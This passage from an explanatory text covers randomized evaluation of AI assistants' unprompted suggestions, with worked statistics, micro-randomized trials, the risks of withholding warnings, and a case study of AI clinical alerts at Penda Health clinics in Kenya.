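Websites sometimes refuse an ad after it has won the auction, which can happen only to a real ad. Google's version therefore runs the simulated auction for both groups and compares the users it predicts will be shown the ad, whether or not the ad appeared. The same rule applies to an assistant. If a user closes the editor before a suggestion appears, the case still belongs to the shown group, because the withheld group contains similar users who can't be identified.

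Johnson and colleagues tested the method on a sports retailer's ads, which targeted people who had recently looked at its products and might well have come back anyway. Over two weeks, the system predicted the ad for 566,377 users, about 70% of whom were allowed to see it. The ads raised visits to the retailer's site by 17% and sales by 11%. Comparing all eligible users instead gave similar estimates, but with variances 5.9 to 16.4 times as large. In *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (2017), the same researchers used the method to analyze 432 experiments and found median increases of 17% in site visits and 8% in conversions, such as purchases.

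Only a user's first ghost ad is strictly comparable with a real ad. A shopper who buys because of the first ad stops receiving ads, while the matching shopper in the control group keeps accumulating ghost ads. An assistant's log has the same problem if evaluators withhold every suggestion from some users, because suggestions change what the other users do next. Randomizing again at each new task avoids this problem, because the users in the two groups then have the same mix of histories on average.

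### Ten thousand moments

Suppose a log contains 10,000 moments at which an assistant would have spoken, each from a different task.

| | Moments | Successful tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown | 5,000 | 3,500 | 70% |
| – and followed | 2,500 | 2,000 | 80% |
| – and not followed | 2,500 | 1,500 | 60% |
| Suggestion withheld | 5,000 | 3,000 | 60% |

The estimated effect of showing is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, is

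√(0.70 × 0.30 / 5,000 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0095.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 8 to 12 points.

The withheld group had 3,000 successes, and by comparison, showing suggestions at the other 5,000 moments caused a net gain of about 500. A developer who counts successes among accepted suggestions would credit the assistant with 2,000, about four times too many. The 80% success rate among followers doesn't measure how much following a suggestion helps, because users chose whether to follow. That effect needs a separate calculation.

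Smaller effects require far more data. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / τ²

moments, where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without the suggestion. If the true effect is 10 points, about 350 moments per group are enough. If suggestions raise success only from 60% to 62%, each group needs about 9,300.

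### What the log of withheld suggestions saves

If the assistant would make one suggestion in 5% of sessions and none in the rest, the 10,000 moments come from 200,000 sessions. Without a log of withheld suggestions, evaluators can't find the 5,000 moments when a suggestion was withheld, so they have to compare all 100,000 sessions in which the assistant was allowed to make suggestions with the 100,000 in which it was not. Because 95% of these sessions had no suggestion to show or withhold, the 10-point effect shrinks to an average of 0.5 points.

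The number of observations needed grows with the square of the factor by which the effect shrinks. An effect 20 times smaller requires 400 times as many observations, or 4 million sessions instead of 10,000 moments. Collecting those 10,000 moments took 200,000 sessions, so the evaluators need about 20 times as many sessions. More generally, if the assistant would speak in a share s of sessions, evaluating without the log multiplies the sessions needed by about 1/s.

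With only the original 200,000 sessions, and a success rate of about 65% in the sessions without a suggestion, the interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points per session. That corresponds to an effect of 2 to 18 points at the moments when the assistant would make a suggestion, so the evaluators could not tell a small improvement from a large one.

### Moments, sessions, users or teams

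An experiment can also withhold all suggestions from randomly chosen sessions, users or teams. The intervals below are for an estimate of 10 points from the same 10,000 moments, spread evenly over 500 users in 50 teams.

| Unit of the draw | What the comparison measures | Main weakness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment | One suggestion, for people used to the assistant | Both groups remember earlier suggestions | 8 to 12 |
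| Session | All suggestions in one sitting | Users carry lessons into the next session | 8 to 12 |
| User | Working with or without suggestions over time | Colleagues pass the advice on | 7 to 13 |
| Team | The same, for people who work together | Teams are few and differ widely | 4 to 16 |

The intervals widen because one person's tasks tend to succeed or fail together. If each unit contributes m moments and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 moments per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so 10,000 moments give as much precision as about 3,400 independent ones. With 200 moments per team and a correlation of 0.05, they give only as much as about 900. Even these wider intervals are valid only if suggestions don't change how often later moments arise. If they do, evaluators who randomize by user or team have to analyze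 either each user's first moment or all tasks, which reduces precision further.

In a four-week trial in early 2024, Alibaba randomized by user which new customer service agents got a message box with AI-generated suggestions, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). The 2,895 agents who got it could adopt, change or ignore the suggestions, and another 3,045 worked without it. Together they handled about 2.56 million chats, but because Alibaba randomized agents, the trial was less precise than if it had randomized each chat.

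Randomizing by moment is best for deciding when an assistant should make a suggestion, since it compares different situations most precisely. A company deciding whether to offer suggestions at all should randomize by user, or by team if colleagues talk about their work, because that comparison includes what people learn and forget over time.

### Micro-randomized trials

Health researchers use the term "micro-randomized trial" for an experiment that randomizes the same person repeatedly. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues proposed the design in *Micro-Randomized Trials* (2015) for phone apps that try to help people at the right moment, such as when a smoker feels a craving. Their main example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive people to walk.

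HeartSteps could send a suggestion at five times of day over 42 days, or 210 decision points per person. At each one, the app sent a suggestion with a probability of 40%, or about two a day. A 50% probability would have given more statistical power, but the researchers wanted to burden people less. If someone was driving or already walking, the app recorded them as unavailable and sent nothing. The analysis covers only the moments when people were available.

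The outcome was the number of steps taken soon after each decision point, which Klasnja and colleagues call a proximal outcome. The distal outcome, or ultimate goal, was regular exercise. For a coding assistant, the proximal outcome might be a correct repair within the hour, and the distal outcome a program still easy to maintain a year later. Randomizing at each decision point is better suited to the proximal outcome than the distal one, because dozens of shown and withheld suggestions all contribute to the same result at the end of the year.

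The design needs few people because it compares each person with themselves at other times. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 participants would be enough to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, even if people were available only half the time.

The trial ran for six weeks with 44 adults. On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the 253 that people otherwise took in the next half hour, an increase of 14% that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The increase was 66% at the start of the study but faded over the weeks, so a one-week trial would have made the app look far more effective than it was over six weeks. Suggestions to go for a walk increased steps by 24% on average, while suggestions to stand up and move around had no detectable effect.

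### The effect such a trial estimates

The usual target of a micro-randomized trial is the causal excursion effect. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) builds its definition from the potential outcomes of a single decision. For decision point t, it can be written as

β(t) = E[Y(past draws, 1) − Y(past draws, 0)],

where the average covers people who are available at that moment. Both terms contain the same past draws, meaning the suggestions that the trial happened to show the person earlier. The effect is an "excursion" because it describes a departure from the trial's own routine at one moment. For outcomes that are either success or failure, Qian, Yoo and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes*, develop a version based on relative risk. In the 10,000-moment example, this ratio is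 0.70/0.60, or about 1.17.

The estimated effect of a suggestion depends on how often the trial shows suggestions. A trial that withholds half of them estimates the effect of one more suggestion on people who have seen about half of the assistant's suggestions. After launch, people would see all of them, and they might trust the assistant more or be more tired of it.

### Trials with language models

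Micro-randomized trials of language models are still rare and small. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week trial with 25 psychotherapy students, who practiced by talking to simulated patients. After each session, the software randomly assigned the student to review either the whole session or particular remarks, with or without AI feedback. The median student was randomized seven times.

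Students who reviewed particular remarks with AI feedback rated the activity 5.90 out of 7 for usefulness, against 4.61 for reviewing the whole session without feedback. But in their next session they made less use of strong questions, one of four skills that the researchers measured. Ratings alone would not have revealed this possible harm. Louie and colleagues suggest that the students may have been trying techniques that the measure didn't cover. The drop could also be chance, because the researchers tested several skills and the interval for this one only just excludes zero. The ratings are uncertain too, because the interval for the difference runs from 0.29 to 2.29 points and students rated only 91 of 171 sessions.

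Some trials of this kind never withhold the suggestion. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a 30-day study that randomly assigned each participant, each day, to one of five methods for choosing a motivational message, some of which used a language model. Everyone received a message each day, so the trial could show which method worked better but not whether a message was better than none.

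### When a suggestion affects later cases

All these comparisons are simplest if a suggestion affects only the task in which it appears, but suggestions often affect later tasks too. A user who learns about repeated queries from a suggestion on Monday may check for one on Thursday, when the assistant makes no suggestion. If Monday's advice helps Thursday's task succeed, the measured difference between tasks with and without suggestions shrinks.

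Colleagues can also pass the advice on to users in the withheld group. Suppose a fifth of those users hear it this way, and it helps them as much as the assistant's suggestion would have. Success in that group rises from 60% to 62%, and the estimated effect falls from 10 points to 8. People can also compete for scarce resources. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give the example of an algorithm that recommends moving patients to intensive care, where a bed given to one patient is unavailable to another. They recommend randomizing whole sites or groups in such cases.

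Their main concern is how a person changes with repeated exposure. They reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with this problem. They distinguish four effects, which this invented example shows for users in the third month after launch.

| What users have had by the third month | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No suggestions at all | 60% |
| Their first suggestion now | 68% |
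| Suggestions all along | 72% |
| Suggestions until now, but none for this task | 57% |

The immediate effect is 68 − 60 = 8 points. The habituation effect, which comes from getting used to the assistant, is 72 − 68 = 4 points. Their sum is the global effect, the 12 points the company gains from the suggestions. The skilling effect is 57 − 60 = −3 points, because people who have relied on the assistant now do worse without it. A trial that withholds an occasional suggestion from long-time users would give an estimate of about 15 points, the difference between 72% and 57%, which overstates the assistant's value because it counts the lost skill as a benefit.

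The error can also go the other way. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people increasingly agree with an algorithm the more they use it. If the algorithm is right with probability μ, full exposure raises agreement by β, and the trial shows a share p of the advice, the estimate from a long trial by moment misses the global effect by

−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β.

If an algorithm is right 80% of the time and agreement rises by 20 points, a trial that shows half the advice underestimates the effect by 6 points, while one that shows 90% underestimates it by 1.2 points. In a second model, where people agree less after seeing mistakes, the trial overestimates the effect. These models are deliberately simple, but they give evaluators a reason to withhold less than half the advice.

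To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning some people to have assistance throughout, some to have none, and others to start or stop at different times. This design avoids the bias but requires more people. In their simulations of growing agreement, it needed more than about 175 decision-makers to be more accurate than randomizing by moment when past exposure mattered a lot, and more than about 3,700 when it mattered little.

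Withholding a suggestion may change how people respond to the next one. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with help from an AI. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who considered themselves experts, acceptance of that advice was 53.3% in the group that had earlier gone without advice and 38.2% in the other. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of silence, though, because the first group also read that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, and saw the words "No advice available", which a silent assistant wouldn't show.

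### Withholding a serious warning

The experiment can harm the users whose suggestions it withholds. In the 10,000-moment example, withholding 5,000 suggestions meant about 500 fewer successful tasks. Few users would object if a failure meant that a report stayed slow for another day. But a random draw could also silence the assistant when it detects that a command is about to delete live customer data. The company's log would then contain the warning that its software withheld. The problem is even more serious in medicine, where researchers in Kenya have studied AI warnings to clinicians.

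The usual defence of randomizing is that nobody yet knows whether the suggestions help. Klasnja and colleagues advise randomizing components for which the evidence is insufficient, and withholding suggestions also protects people from bad ones. If the feature is new, the withheld group is no worse off than everyone was before its release. This defence is good for ordinary suggestions but weak for the deletion warning, because the danger is plain and a needless warning wastes only a few seconds. It is weaker still if users already rely on warnings and take the absence of one to mean that an action is safe.

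The simplest remedy is to exempt severe cases from withholding. Before the trial, the evaluators write a rule, such as "always show a warning about deleting live data", and the software applies it before randomly choosing which suggestions to withhold. The trial then doesn't measure the value of those warnings, and if they are the most valuable ones, its result understates the assistant's value. The rule will also miss some severe cases. A person who reviews the log during the trial can still pass on a withheld warning, but the case has to stay in the withheld group, because moving it would remove the most dangerous cases from that group only.

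Another remedy is to delay a suggestion instead of withholding it. The assistant could warn some users while they are writing the command and others just before it runs. Comparing the two groups would show whether an earlier warning is better, but not whether a warning is better than none. A company can also introduce the whole feature to different teams in different months until everyone has it, comparing the teams that have it with those still waiting. With either kind of delay, users can still lose data while they wait.

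Evaluators can also stop the trial early. After 2,000 of the 10,000 moments, a 10-point difference would already be more than four standard errors from zero. Stopping there would mean withholding 1,000 suggestions instead of 5,000, and losing about 100 successful tasks. The evaluators have to fix the checking times and a strict threshold in advance, because if they check often against the usual threshold, they will eventually find a difference that passes it by chance. Even with a strict threshold, trials that stop early tend to overestimate the effect.

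They could instead withhold only 10% of suggestions for the whole trial, which also keeps the number withheld at 1,000. The interval would run from about 7 to 13 points, compared with about 6 to 14 for the trial that stops early. But this trial would take five times as long.

Whichever remedy evaluators choose, users should know that the assistant will sometimes withhold suggestions. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a field experiment in which the 11 teaching assistants were told that AI-written feedback drafts would accompany some of the submissions they graded. Such a notice may make people check their own work more carefully, which would raise the success rate without suggestions and make the assistant look less useful. That drawback is acceptable because users who know about the trial are less likely to assume that nothing is wrong when no suggestion appears.

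## A worked case: AI warnings to clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an AI tool called AI Consult that warns clinicians about possible mistakes while they write up a visit. Researchers have compared clinicians with and without the tool in two large randomized studies. In both, physicians who read the notes rated the decisions of clinicians with the tool more highly, but neither study detected a benefit to patients.

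Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. When an officer fills in a field such as the diagnosis and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a checkmark, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge but does not have to act on. The yellow and red alerts are unrequested suggestions because the officer never asks for them.

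In an earlier version of the tool, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had used this version. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 of these the advice reached the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool helped reduce a risk in the clinician's first draft. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits.

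Penda then made the advice automatic so that it would cover every visit. Penda first tried checking the notes only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the treatment to the patient and found it awkward to change the plan.

### The 2025 study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied the automatic version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the others, it ran in shadow mode, logging its alerts without showing them. The analysis covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without.

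The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859 visits with the tool where the paper lists 20,589, so the discrepancy probably comes from two swapped digits. It is too small to affect the results.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 in four categories, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover the period from 1 March, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool. Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the notes.

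| Type of error | Reduction according to physicians | Reduction according to GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 46.5% |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% |

These are relative reductions. The paper also reports that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Together, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics left both reductions about the same.

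The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement like this tends to make a real difference look smaller, so it can't explain the lower error rates.

A shared bias in favour of fuller notes could explain some of the reduction. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. If an alert prompts an officer to write down an examination they had already done, the rating improves without any change in care. As Korom and colleagues acknowledge, GPT-4.1 may be even more prone to this bias, because a similar model had checked the notes as the clinicians wrote them. The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

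OpenAI paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these interests could bias the result, but using rated notes as the main outcome favoured a tool that improves notes.

### "Left in red" and learning

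To track whether clinicians acted on alerts, Penda used the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the notes was still red at its final check. If a clinician fixes the problem, the next check will usually return yellow or green. At the start, the rate was 35 to 40% for clinicians both with and without the tool, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. Their rate fell to 20%, while the rate without the tool stayed at about 40%.

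With the tool, 80% of visits ended without a red alert, but so did about 60% of visits in which nobody could see the alerts. The shadow log provides this comparison, which makes the 80% figure far more informative than an acceptance rate.

The share of visits in which the first check of at least one part of the notes was red also fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, but stayed at 45 to 50% without it. This suggests that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Alerts about a patient's history could also have lowered the rate by improving the first diagnosis in the same visit, but the rate fell for history checks too.

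By the end of the study, the groups differed by 10 to 15 percentage points at the first check and by about 20 points at the last, so at least half of the final gap seems to have existed before clinicians responded to the alerts. If Penda had randomized single alerts instead of clinicians, both groups would have shared what clinicians learned from earlier alerts, and comparing them would not have measured that learning.

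It is less clear whether the clinicians became better at medicine or at writing notes that avoid warnings, especially since Penda was comparing their rates. The colours carried some medical information. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red, against 21% of those left in green. For the choice of tests, though, the error rates were 29% for red and 31% for green, so the colour was almost uninformative.

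Learning also complicates comparing only the visits that triggered red alerts, which a shadow log makes possible. Among visits with at least one red alert about the diagnosis, diagnostic errors were 32% lower with the tool, twice the reduction across all visits. But clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid some red alerts, and the visits that still triggered one may have been harder or involved less attentive clinicians. Visits with red alerts are therefore not fully comparable between the two groups. Comparing all visits avoids this problem.

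### Patients in the 2025 study

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit. Only about 39% of patients answered. Of those, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The study was too small to detect a difference of this size, and Korom and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

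Good care may even look worse on some outcome measures. Patients who had received medication that the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate medication (7.9% versus 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If so, a tool that prevents needless antibiotics could lead more patients to visit another clinic, and an evaluator might count that as a failure.

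The study also raised the problem of withholding serious warnings. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who didn't have the tool. The shadow log contained several red alerts to examine the patient's heart and lungs more closely. In the group with the tool, an infant died after several red alerts about low oxygen, which the clinician may never have seen because the display was still unreliable. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable, but nobody knows whether either patient would have lived if the clinician had seen and followed the alerts.

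### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether the tool helps patients. The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended, and enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers in all 16 clinics. Of these officers, 52 were randomly assigned to have the tool and 51 to work without it. Some officers in the group without the tool had probably used it until the week before the trial, and anything they had learned from it would make the two groups more alike.

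The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of Kenyan family physicians then decided which events counted as failures, without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this ratio corresponds to a risk about 23% lower.

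The most likely reason is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. The invented figures below illustrate a case in which one clinic treats sicker patients than another and the tool cuts failures by a quarter in both.

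| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 6 of 600 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because more of its patients come from the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjustment largely removes the problem by giving most weight to comparisons within the same clinic.

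The adjusted figure is the better guide, since differences between clinics aren't an effect of the tool. But its interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so it is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a slight harm. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than it seems because each clinic had only about 12 failures on average and the model pulls the clinics' estimates towards the overall result.

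Readers could conclude that the tool increased or reduced treatment failures, depending on which news story they read. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) gives the failure rates of 2.2% and 2.0% but not the adjusted odds ratio. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story from the broadcaster NPR, reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is the decrease in the adjusted odds of failure, and the number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

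### Ratings and red alerts in the trial

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance, so the trial confirmed the earlier finding with different raters and less involvement from OpenAI. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

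The panel then reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, about half of those definitely and the rest mostly. It judged 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and was neutral about the remaining 4%. Because the panel reviewed only red alerts, it could not find serious mistakes that the tool had marked green.

| Clinician's response to the red alert | Share of alerts |
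|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Clinicians therefore seem to have left a good deal of sound advice unused.

### Why better-rated decisions may not help patients measurably

At least four explanations could account for the gap between the ratings and the outcomes, and they make different predictions.

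| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Failures were too rare for the trial to detect a benefit | A much larger trial would find fewer failures with the tool |
| Most illnesses clear up by themselves | The benefit is concentrated in a few patients, and small on average even in a huge trial |
| Notes improved more than care did | People who examine the patients see less improvement than people who read the notes |
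| Clinicians followed only part of the advice | Outcomes improve if clinicians follow more of it |

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Smaller effects would require far more patients, according to the sample-size formula for randomized moments with the trial's own 50% allowance for similarity between patients of the same officer. Detecting a 23% fall would take about 39,000 patients, and detecting a 13% fall, in line with the reduction in treatment errors in 2025, would take about 128,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of 139,000. Low power explains why the trial couldn't settle the question, but it isn't evidence that the tool works, because a useless tool would have produced the same kind of result.

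Illnesses that resolve on their own limit how much the tool could help. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and treatment did not fail for 98% of those seen without the tool. The tool could therefore have prevented treatment failure in at most about 2% of patients. The trial showed no sign that the effect differed between patients with hypertension, diabetes or malnutrition and everyone else, but with only 196 failures in total, it was unlikely to detect a difference.

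Some evidence also suggests that notes improved more than care. When the researchers looked at specific decisions instead of overall ratings, they found no clear gains. Among feverish patients, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool, compared with 46% without it. Correct treatment included giving no antibiotics when none were needed. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed hypertension in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% without it. Both differences could be due to chance. The software also let officers copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, which could improve a rating with little effect on the visit. But spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, so the tool seems to have changed some prescriptions too.

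In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used a similar tool in two Nigerian clinics to test this explanation more directly. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then received feedback from a language model and could revise the plan. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The researchers therefore had a plan written with the feedback and one written without it for every patient, but they could not observe how the patient would have fared under either.

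The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported that the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians who had examined the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced that share by less than one percentage point. Plans that lacked a needed medication became 2.5 points less common, but useless tests increased. The feedback led the workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and one of each was positive.

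For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from the written record. They found that the feedback reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 points, whereas the physicians who had examined the same patients found a reduction of 4 points that could be due to chance. The third explanation predicts this difference, but the evidence isn't decisive. The intervals for the two estimates overlap, and the researchers had picked these patients partly because their plans had received extreme ratings. The academic physicians may also have been right, since they had more training and gave more weight to treating high blood pressure, whose benefits may take years to appear.

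Partial compliance is the weakest explanation for the gap between ratings and outcomes, because it should hold back both. It may still limit the tool's overall effect. In the 2025 study, the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% once Penda started coaching, and the 2026 trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool. Randomly assigning coaching to some officers would show whether greater compliance helps patients.

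More than one of these explanations can be true, and the evidence best fits a mixture of the first three. The tool probably improved some decisions and improved the notes more, mostly for patients who would have recovered anyway. To learn how well raters' scores predict outcomes, evaluators have to check them against cases with known results. The same problem arises when no experiment is possible.

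### The infant with a heart murmur

Press coverage of the trial opens with the case of a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. She then received a yellow alert with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect and started treatment. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri told Michigan Public.

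Her account is good evidence that the tool can bring a serious problem to a clinician's attention. But nobody observed how the visit would have gone without the alert. Njeri might have listened to the boy's chest anyway, or another clinician might have found the murmur at his next visit, perhaps early enough that the delay wouldn't have mattered. The visit also took place months after the trial, and it reached the public because it was striking. Alerts that sent clinicians looking for heart defects that weren't there don't make the news, and neither do defects the tool overlooked. Njeri finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time.

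Even if the alert did rescue this child, the story doesn't show how often that happens. If the tool rescued one such child in every 1,000 patients, there would have been about five in the trial group that had the tool. The trial could easily have missed all of them, because a baby who goes home with an undetected heart defect and gets over his cold may seem well 14 days later.

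## Estimating the effect of following a suggestion

Clinicians in the 2026 Kenyan trial fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts. If such alerts do little for patients, the advice may be poor, or it may be good but rarely followed. We can't tell which from the effect of showing a suggestion, because that effect depends on both how good the advice is and how many people follow it. The effect of following a suggestion is the average gain from taking the suggested course among people who take it only because the assistant suggested it.

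Comparing followers with decliners doesn't measure this gain, because users chose whether to follow. In the log of 10,000 moments, 80% of followers succeeded, compared with 60% of decliners. That 20-point gap could appear even if the advice were worthless, if the users who followed it were skilled enough to succeed 80% of the time anyway. The comparison can also understate the gain, if users follow mainly when their own plan is going badly and decline when it is sound.

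Adding the withheld group to the comparison doesn't help. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide for people who run field experiments, gives the example of a trial in which 20 people don't take their assigned treatment. Comparing the 80 people who took it with the 120 who didn't puts those 20 in the untreated group, and they are unlikely to be a random selection.

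### Showing as encouragement

An experimenter can't make users follow a suggestion, but can encourage a random half of them to follow it by showing it to them. *Bridging preference-based instrumental variable studies and cluster-randomized encouragement experiments* (Zhang, Heng and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a randomized encouragement design, in which people are encouraged at random but choose for themselves whether to take the treatment. In one of its examples, randomly chosen villages in Indonesia received vitamin A supplements for young children, but not all the children took them.

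With an assistant, showing the suggestion (Z) is the encouragement and taking the suggested course (D) is the treatment. Z is then an instrument, a variable that changes what people do and is otherwise unconnected to the outcome.

The method sorts users into groups by what they would do in each case. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993; journal version 1996) names these groups. The suggestion here is to repair the query instead of building the cache.

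| Type | If the suggestion appears | If it doesn't | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | Repair the query | Build the cache | 40% |
| Always-takers | Repair the query | Repair the query | 10% |
| Never-takers | Build the cache | Build the cache | 50% |
| Defiers | Build the cache | Repair the query | None, by assumption |

In the log, 10% of users in the withheld group repaired the query unprompted, so if there are no defiers, 10% of all users are always-takers. Half of the shown group declined the suggestion, so 50% are never-takers. The remaining 40% are compliers.

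Because a coin toss decided who saw the suggestion, both groups contain the same mix of types, apart from chance. Always-takers repair the query in both groups, and never-takers in neither. If the message has no other effect on them, they succeed equally often in both groups, and the whole 10-point effect of showing comes from the compliers. Call their average gain λ. Then

0.40 × λ = 10 points, so λ = 10 / 0.40 = 25 points.

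Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved the general result:

λ = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]).

The estimate divides the effect of showing the suggestion by the change in the share of users who follow it. If the moments are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 20 to 30 points. The estimate becomes too imprecise to be useful when a suggestion hardly changes what people do. If the suggestion had raised the share of users who repair the query only from 10% to 14%, the interval would extend almost 50 points either side of the estimate.

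Many logs lack the data needed to calculate the denominator, because users in the withheld group have no "Accept" button to press. Evaluators have to check whether the code these users wrote matches the suggestion they never saw. Assuming that nobody in the withheld group repaired the query would give 10 / 0.50 = 20 points, which is too low. Evaluators should check the shown group's code in the same way, because some users copy a suggestion by hand.

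### Whom the 25 points describe

Suppose that 400 of the 500 users who repaired the query unprompted succeeded. We can then find each type's success rate by subtraction. In the withheld group, 4,500 users built the cache and 2,600 of them succeeded. About 2,500 were never-takers, and based on the shown group, 1,500 of them would succeed. That leaves 1,100 successes among 2,000 compliers, a success rate of 55%.

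| Type | Success with the suggestion shown | Success with it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 80% | 55% |
| Always-takers | 80% | 80% |
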